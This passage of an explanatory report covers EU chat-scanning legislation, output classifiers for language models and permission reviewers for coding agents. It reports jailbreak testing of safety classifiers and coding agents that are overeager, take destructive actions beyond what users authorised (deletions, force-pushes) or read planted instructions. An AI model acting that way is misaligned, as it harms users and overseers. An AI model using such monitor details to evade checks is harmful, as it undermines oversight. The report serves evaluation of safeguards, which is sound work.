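| Grooming | Adults approaching children online in order to abuse them | A classifier for conversations |

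Grooming is the hardest of the three to detect, because the evidence is spread over many messages that may each be innocent. The Commission's impact assessment quotes one figure for it, from Microsoft, which reported that reviewers dismissed 12 of every 100 conversations its tool flagged. That is a precision of 88% by the company's own count, but the figure doesn't show how many cases the tool missed. In November 2025, a group of security researchers responded to a Council draft that included automated text analysis. In a letter that Breyer quotes, they wrote that AI is "far from being precise enough" for such tasks.

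The three scopes do not quite cover every position. In a formal statement published by the Council of the EU (2025), Italy wanted companies to search only for known material or, at most, for new images that the police had found in ordinary investigations. Software could match those new images from a list too, so Italy's compromise would have extended the list without allowing classifiers. Italy cited the EU's data protection authorities, which had taken a similar position.

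### The votes of 2026

The temporary exception was due to end on 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed to extend it by two years. EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, asked Parliament to reject the extension unless it ruled out untargeted scanning, excluded new material and lasted no more than a year. The groups gave accuracy as their reason for excluding new material.

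Parliament came close to agreeing with them. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a blog post updated into 2026, Tsai (2025) quotes Breyer's account of the March votes. Members first removed the automated assessment of unknown photographs and texts from the proposal, by a majority of one. They then rejected the rest of the proposal, by 311 votes to 228 according to eucrim. The exception lapsed, and for more than three months companies had no clear legal basis for searching private messages, even for known images.

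The governments revived the law in July under a procedure in which Parliament could stop it only with 361 votes, an absolute majority of its members. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, reports that the law went through although 314 members voted against it and 276 in favour, with 17 abstaining. An amendment to limit scanning to suspects identified by a court received 322 votes for and 255 against, but failed because it also needed an absolute majority.

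Parliament did secure an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages. EU countries adopted the result on 23 July (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, as it is now called, is valid until 3 April 2028 and still lets companies search unencrypted messages for all three kinds of content. Breyer calls the exemption symbolic because companies were not scanning encrypted messages anyway.

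### What each side wants, and why

By late November the negotiators disagreed mainly over what companies may look for and whose messages they may search. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that lists at least nine governments in favour of the full scope. Several others would accept known and new material, and some want known material only. France and Hungary called the inclusion of grooming a red line.

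Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament's negotiators want to limit searches to known material in the accounts of particular users, and to require a judge's permission. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. Citing the Council's note on the September talks, Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency until the end of the year, has no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders for private messages.

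Child protection groups think that limiting detection to known material would abandon the children who most need help. A match on an old image often concerns a child whom the police identified years ago, but a new image may show abuse that is still going on. ECPAT (2026), a network of organisations against the sexual exploitation of children, argues that detecting unknown material "is how new victims are found" and calls a limit to known images a profound step backwards. The IWF wants a permanent law because companies will not keep up voluntary detection on an insecure legal basis. Its *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) describes voluntary detection and a secure legal basis as inseparable. The Commission's representative said in the November talks that legal uncertainty already keeps some companies from searching on a large scale across the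 EU.

LinkedIn's 25 new files are a small piece of evidence for ECPAT's claim. Spain gave more evidence when it told the other governments that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This shows that abuse material gets past the checks now in place, but not whether a classifier would have stopped it or whether a better list would have been enough.

The researchers who oppose the law published an open letter around the beginning of December, their fifth since 2023. On 1 December it had 594 signatures from people with a relevant doctorate or similar standing, according to *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A day later it had more than 650, according to *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (Alvy, 2026).

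The signatories consider perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and see no reliable way to detect new material or grooming in encrypted conversations. They warn that routine scanning with an error rate of a few per cent would expose the private pictures and messages of millions of innocent people to strangers, and that companies might store that material for years or pass it on to organisations such as NCMEC. They also mention the intimate pictures that teenagers send each other, which pose the same problem for a classifier as Mark's photographs did. Finally, they fear that attackers could cause false matches against innocent people and that governments could turn the system against their critics, an objection also raised in the dispute over scanning on devices.

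The first argument is well supported. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* notes that Preneel, whose study with Leblanc-Albarel found so many false matches among faces, also signed a similar letter in September 2025. The warning about millions of people is much stronger against classifiers than against lists. At the 1% error rate in Alvy's example, a classifier raises a million false alarms for every 100 million harmless items. For PhotoDNA at its stricter threshold with a list of a million entries, even the Leuven estimate for faces is about 5,000 for the same number of items. An error rate of a few per cent is plausible for a classifier with a low cut-off, but nobody has measured a rate close to that for matching against a list of that size.

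The signatories compare routine scanning to a camera in every living room that sends footage of possible domestic disputes to the police. The comparison is fair for a classifier, which also assesses private scenes that nobody has seen before. A matcher is closer to a camera that can recognise only a fixed set of stolen paintings, though people may still not want one in their living rooms.

In September 2025 the signatories of the earlier letter went further, writing that no machine-learning algorithm can detect unknown CSAM without "a large number of errors". Nobody outside the companies has the data to confirm or refute this for current classifiers. If Thorn's figures hold up on ordinary traffic, a service with billions of uploads would still wrongly flag many of them, though far fewer than one in a hundred. A public test by auditors with lawful access to the pictures, similar to NCMEC's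 audit of its hash list, would provide better evidence on this point than another letter.

The researchers and Parliament would both confine searches to suspects. This answers the objection to searching everyone and weakens the objection to classifiers. If the police already have grounds to suspect somebody, the software checks far fewer innocent people's pictures and a flag is much more likely to be right. A law could then reasonably allow classifiers in suspects' accounts and only matching, or no search, in everyone else's. Parliament would require named targets and a judge's approval, and would still limit searches to known material, which is stricter than the argument from error rates requires.

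Child protection groups have a good objection to targeting, however. Police often first learn of a suspect from a company's report. If companies could search only the accounts of people already under suspicion, the first lead would have to come from a victim, an undercover officer or another user, and nobody knows how many cases would be lost.

### The December talks

Until late November the negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep end-to-end encrypted messages out of the permanent law. On 1 December, the French news service Contexte published a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association reads it as removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warns that this could allow scanning on users' devices.

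Reuter also describes a possible deal in which companies could keep voluntarily searching everyone and authorities could also issue detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, called this compromise ridiculous because Parliament had asked for targeted searches in place of mass scanning, not in addition to it. On the same day, the IWF urged the Irish government to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

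The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Reuter's article from that afternoon doesn't include the outcome. He thought it far from certain that the negotiators would finish at their next meeting with Parliament, set for 8 December. If they don't finish then, companies can keep using classifiers on unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until April 2028.

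## Checking what a language model writes

AI companies check what their own models produce. They use lists to catch copies of existing code and images, and classifiers to judge new text.

### Copilot and public code

GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The model behind it learned from public code and sometimes reproduces that code, so a programmer can end up using someone else's work without meeting its licence terms. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), Copilot has had an option since June 2022 to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code.

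A GitHub executive describes the comparison (Salva, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*). The software removes all spaces, tabs and line breaks from the suggestion, so that different indentation cannot hide a copy, and looks up the result in an index of the public code on GitHub. If a suggestion longer than about 150 characters matches, Copilot discards it and tries the next one.

Users can also allow matches. Copilot then shows them where the code appears and its licence, if it finds one. This is often more useful than blocking, because many licences let people reuse code as long as they credit its author.

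According to Salva, about 1% of suggestions match, mostly when a programmer has just started a project or file and the model has little context. This figure is a flag rate, not an error rate, because the filter treats a distinctive piece of someone's work the same as a routine that thousands of people have written in the same way.

The filter also misses some copies. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so recent code may not be in it, and the index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere.

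### Near copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to find out how much exact matching can achieve. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model added a token, the filter checked whether it would complete a short sequence found in the training data. If so, the model had to pick a different token.

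The researchers made these lookups fast with a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally matches one that isn't stored. They stored only sequences that occurred more than once in the training data, because models are more likely to memorise those. This kept the table for 800 gigabytes of text to 1.6 gigabytes.

They also had to choose how long a sequence must be to count as a match. If the minimum length is too short, the filter blocks common phrases, and if it is too long, the filter misses real copying. Choosing the distance threshold for a perceptual hash involves the same tradeoff.

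The filter stopped every exact copy of a stored sequence, but the models still produced text that a person would consider nearly identical, sometimes when nobody was trying to get past the filter. In a separate measurement without the filter, counting near copies as well as exact ones revealed up to twice as much memorised text, so an exact filter would have missed up to half of it. But Ippolito and colleagues warned that a looser definition could also flag text that no human judge would call a copy.

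Later work has found memorisation on a much larger scale. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests on four commercial models, all of which reproduced large parts of copyrighted books almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of one book, the highest figure in the tests. A legal article, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), adds that a model can sometimes produce a near copy of a work even if nobody can extract the exact text.

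### Hash lists for pictures

Some ChatGPT users have uploaded child sexual abuse images and asked for descriptions of them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes two checks on uploads. One compares them with hashes of known CSAM from OpenAI's child safety team and Thorn's library, and the other uses Thorn's classifier to look for new material. When OpenAI finds CSAM, it refuses the request, bans the user and reports the case to NCMEC.

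OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The total doesn't separate hash matches from other detections, so we can't tell from it how much the list contributes. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* advises developers whose products handle images or video to consider perceptual hashing.

OpenAI doesn't mention hash matching for the pictures its models generate. Matching against a list of known pictures would probably catch few of them, because most are new. The main exception would be a light edit of a listed picture, but the check on uploads should already have blocked the original.

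For requests to create child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI relies on the model's training, checks on prompts, classifiers that consider context, and human review of what they flag. These defences are hard to test because US law forbids the company from using CSAM, even simulated, to do so.

### What a list can describe

Copilot also cuts off suggestions that contain email addresses, IP addresses or credentials such as passwords and access keys. Matching works well for text with a fixed format. An ordinary IP address is four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots, so a single pattern covers every such address. Many access keys have a fixed opening and length, so a pattern can catch a key that isn't on any list. A password made of ordinary words has no such format, so a pattern would miss it.

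Matching suits copied code, leaked keys and listed images because the problem is the particular text or picture. It works poorly for dangerous instructions, which are a problem because of what the reader learns. Instructions for a weapon, like a bread recipe, can be written in thousands of ways without repeating a sentence, and a model can write a new version every time someone asks. So the share of harmful outputs that repeat a listed text, *r*, would be close to zero however long the list was.

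A list of suspicious words would catch more, but it would also flag chemistry textbooks, news reports and safety advice, so a monitor for dangerous instructions has to classify text by its meaning.

### From written rules to a running score

Anthropic trained classifiers to check for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Reliable answers to every question could guide an amateur through the whole process of making a weapon, while a single answer may be of little use to them.

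*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for what is forbidden and what is allowed. Its rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines. The allowed categories are essential for limiting false alarms, much as an image classifier needs innocent family photographs among its training examples.

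A language model without the usual safety training then writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, so the classifiers learn to recognise the content in many forms. The developers also add harmless material collected by contractors to the training data.

They use these examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a cut-off, the software stops the answer. Users see the text as the model produces it, so a check at the end would come too late.

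During training, the output classifier learns to predict the label of the whole answer from its beginning. At first, the developers compare the label with the score at each token. They gradually switch to the highest score so far:

*p*ₜ = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the score after token *t*. This matches how the classifier works in use, because one score above the cut-off ends the answer and later low scores cannot restart it.

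### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten questions, though nine had them for more than six. One report had looked like a complete success until Anthropic found that its own software had kept sending text after the classifier flagged it.

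The prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A refusal rate that high should also make a monitor hard to get past.

Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

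The paper's abstract gives both sets of results, but they come from different systems. Nobody in the paid programme attacked the version with the low refusal rate. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38 points. The 0.38 figure is also imprecise, because it represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so an average over all traffic understates the effect on chemists.

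### Reading both sides at once

Classifiers that checked the question and the answer separately could miss attacks that looked harmless unless the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the conversation. It used 50% more compute than the previous generation, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

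Their solution was to screen all traffic with a check that uses little compute and send only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first check can then raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only triggers the second check. In one version, a small classifier sent about 10% of the traffic to the second check.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first check, which needs even less computation. As a model writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. For a mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

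Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is tricky. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph, but one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If the probe has to predict the final label at every token, it learns to give the shared paragraph a score of one half. The developers avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and giving each position in the answer a weight in training:

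*w*ₜ ∝ exp(*z*ₜ/τ)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score before it is converted to a probability, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the answer later becomes harmful. A confident alarm on a harmless answer gets a large weight, so the probe learns to avoid such alarms.

In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, which Anthropic had trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores to reach a verdict, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. This worked better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier made fewer of the same mistakes. Critics of Apple's plan had wanted the same independence between its two perceptual hashes.

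| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to the first system. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

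The saving in computing cost is the clearest result. The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone.

The final system reduces refusals less than the abstract suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% from 2025. But their figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and since it includes any correct refusals, the false positive rate is very unlikely to be higher.

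The evidence on jailbreaks is thin because the testers found so few. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a one in nine chance of finding no more than one. The three systems that read the question and answer together had a total of eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate checks. These totals support reading the two together more strongly than they support any particular version.

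No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Fable 5 and its fallbacks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for a much wider range of requests. They covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. After a false alarm, therefore, the user usually got a weaker answer rather than no answer.

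This made it easier to accept more false alarms. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. The earlier refusal rate of 0.05% was per request, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. At that earlier rate, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals were independent.

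An outside programme found no universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

The false alarms also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic writes in the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

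Anthropic also uses a slower check that doesn't block anything. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask the model after each reply whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

With Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both missed. A 1% rate would be high for a check that blocks answers, but this method only makes a preliminary assessment. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

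### Adding an entry or retraining

Adding a confirmed abuse image to a hash list is simple and, apart from occasional false matches, affects only copies of that image. If the entry was a mistake, deleting it reverses the effect. However, how quickly the list is updated depends on the people who run it, as Copilot's index shows.

Updating a classifier takes more work. In June, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Retraining can change how a classifier labels any request, including those unrelated to the original problem, so developers have to test the whole classifier again.

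The same process can reduce false alarms. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice to allow harmless uses, produced new training examples, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests. People asking about their lab results or symptoms got the improvement in August, two months after the launch. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

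The extra work that a classifier requires makes it possible to forbid things that nobody has yet written. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but let it find the rest so that people can fix them. No list of texts could express that rule. The set of forbidden flaws also changes whenever competing models improve, so the classifier can become out of date even if nobody invents a new attack.

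Some monitors, such as the self-assessment method, avoid retraining by giving a general language model written instructions. A developer can change the rule quickly by editing the instructions, but still has to test what else the edit changes. Sharma and colleagues tried this approach first but preferred trained classifiers, which need less computation and can learn from examples of their own mistakes.

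## Fixed rules and trained reviewers for the actions of coding agents

Auto mode in Claude Code also gives written instructions to a general language model, but this model reviews actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Fixed rules settle most tool calls before they reach the reviewing model.

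### One deletion, step by step

In the earlier example of the developer with a full disk, the agent tries to run `rm -r old_runs`. Claude Code first compares the call with any rules that she or her employer has written. A deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule prompts her for approval, and a narrow allow rule lets the call run. In this example, none of these rules covers the command.

Claude Code then lets through calls that only read, along with edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that the user can review such edits through version control, and that checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. The exemption doesn't cover a few sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings. Deleting a folder from the command line is neither a read nor an edit, so this call goes to the model.

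The model receives only the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions, the agent's earlier tool calls (except simple lookups) and the proposed command. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself, because a persuasive explanation could lead the model to approve a bad command. It also removes what the tools returned, since a web page or file might contain planted instructions.

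In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs. If it answers yes, the same model gets the same input again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason before deciding. Like the output classifiers for weapons questions, this design runs the more compute-intensive check only on the few cases that a fast one flags.

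The default rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can override this rule only by describing the exact action. A request to clear temporary files doesn't describe deleting `old_runs`, so the model should block the command.

Since version 2.1.208, a blocked agent in most sessions gets only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the call, instead of the written reason it used to get. The agent now has less help finding a safer approach, but also less information about what wording might get past the classifier.

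Without the tool results, the reviewing model can't always tell where an agent got a value. If an agent looks up a list of running jobs and then cancels job abc123, the model can't tell whether the ID came from the list or the agent made it up. The same problem arises when a forced deletion names its target only through a variable set from earlier output. Auto mode blocks such a deletion until the command contains the actual path or the user names it. For commands that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the version control system and passes the result to the model.

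Anthropic also tried giving the model the agent's messages and the tool results, which made it worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the tool calls, the model missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

### From 8.5% to 0.4%

An agent can do harm because it is overeager, misunderstands how much a command will affect, reads instructions that somebody has planted, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode for overeagerness and misunderstandings because its staff had recorded real examples of both. The March 2026 results for auto mode cover three sets of actions.

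| | Harmless calls blocked, real traffic (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions missed, real (52) | Data leaks missed, synthetic (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real traffic came from Anthropic's employees. In 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would flag about 850, and the second would release about 95% of those, leaving 40 blocked. The second stage can only release calls that the first stage flagged, so it cannot lower the share of missed actions. It released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

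The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. A developer also can't tell from the 0.4% alone how many of her alarms will be real, because that depends on the base rate.

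An outside test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for tasks in running and maintaining software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open how much the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones.

Part of the reason is that 36.8% of all actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the model, so a better model would not have caught any of them. But among the 160 actions that did reach the model, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

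Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workload, which seems right. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and most people's requests are probably clearer. The test also dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed the model and added dozens of default rules. The test still shows that a miss rate measured on one set of tasks can be a very poor guide to the rate on another.

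### Danger and consent

Anthropic found that in most of auto mode's misses, the model had correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared codebase. But it had wrongly treated something in the session as permission. In some cases, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), which doesn't mention a force-push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated that as approval for the new one too. Anthropic tried rewriting the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

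A list of commands could not settle these cases, just as it could not settle whether to delete `old_runs`. Neither could a list of permissive phrases, because what a phrase permits depends on the session. "Clean up" might reasonably cover deleting the leftovers of a failed build in one session, but not deleting anything that matters in the next.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces 500 test scenarios with harmless requests and no attacker, and describes the risk as one of authorisation. An agent can complete its task and still do damage along the way, since users rarely say what is off limits. The developer never told her agent to leave `old_runs` alone, because it didn't occur to her that she needed to.

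Auto mode's instructions are meant to leave less to the model's judgement. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. These instructions are also rules, but a model has to apply them to whatever the user wrote.

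Consent is also hard to track when an agent hands part of its work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the handover before the second agent starts, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It also checks each of the second agent's actions and reviews them all again at the end.

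Users can set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have looked at it. The model then blocks matching actions that it would otherwise allow. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that set the limit. For a limit that has to hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which neither the model nor anything said in the session can override.

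A fixed rule can also require the user's approval. An ask rule for `git push`, for example, makes Claude Code prompt the user every time, and the model can't approve the command itself. This helps only if the user reads the prompt.

### How command rules decay

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A high rate is expected because most of the prompts concern routine commands. But users who tire of the prompts may add rules that are too broad. Someone who has approved ten slightly different Python commands in a morning may add a rule that permits every command starting with `python`, which allows the agent to do almost anything.

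Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a general-purpose programming language. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a shell rule had one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of the users with such rules, just under half did. The share of active users with shell rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

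OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed the command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

Such a list still works exactly as written, but the connection between its entries and anybody's judgement weakens. When a reviewer at a clearinghouse looks at a picture, the new entry covers that picture and close copies of it, whereas a developer who looks at one harmless command adds an entry that covers thousands of commands she has never seen.

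Narrow rules avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends rules for specific commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, over rules for `python` or `curl`. The company's own rules let Codex view pull requests and inspect servers without asking for approval, but the examples cover only subcommands that change nothing (OpenAI, 2026). For network access, OpenAI keeps lists of permitted and forbidden domains, and any unfamiliar domain needs approval. Administrators can also impose requirements that individual users cannot override. That probably helps, because the prompts don't interrupt the work of the people who maintain these lists.

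Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, which requires Anthropic to keep a list of the rules that are too broad. Until version 2.1.236, that list left out Monitor, a tool that also runs shell commands. If a user had a rule allowing every use of Monitor, those commands ran without the model checking them.

People without a technical background have a different problem when they write rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set standing rules in plain language. Those who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

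Participants with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, a person approved 133 and an "allow" rule permitted the other 15.

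Yan compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show that the rules caused the extra approvals. But it does show that a rule that only asks for approval won't stop an unsafe action if the approval is given.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people's answers to permission prompts. It hired, through a research company, 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and once per session the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

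The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The combined results are as follows.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused only six. Asking these testers as well as the model would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

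The result is strong evidence against relying on habitual approval, but it doesn't show how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and someone responsible for a production database might read prompts more closely. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

The study also tested recognition of danger more than judgement of consent. The dangerous command didn't arise from the agent's work, so the session probably contained little that could be mistaken for permission. The 89% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of overeager actions auto mode would catch in ordinary use. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers and the model refused, so they give recall without the false positive rate.

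Anthropic designed, paid for and published the study of its own product. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in a blog post that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

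This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. They may well have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets out what the agent will do before it starts, which is easier to judge than a single command in the middle of the job. Reviewing a plan also lets users say what they do and don't want, which is what auto mode's model most often misjudges.

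### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits, such as reaching a website. Auto-review sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026, and that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions.

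One example of the system's use inside OpenAI covers 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have required an interruption for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

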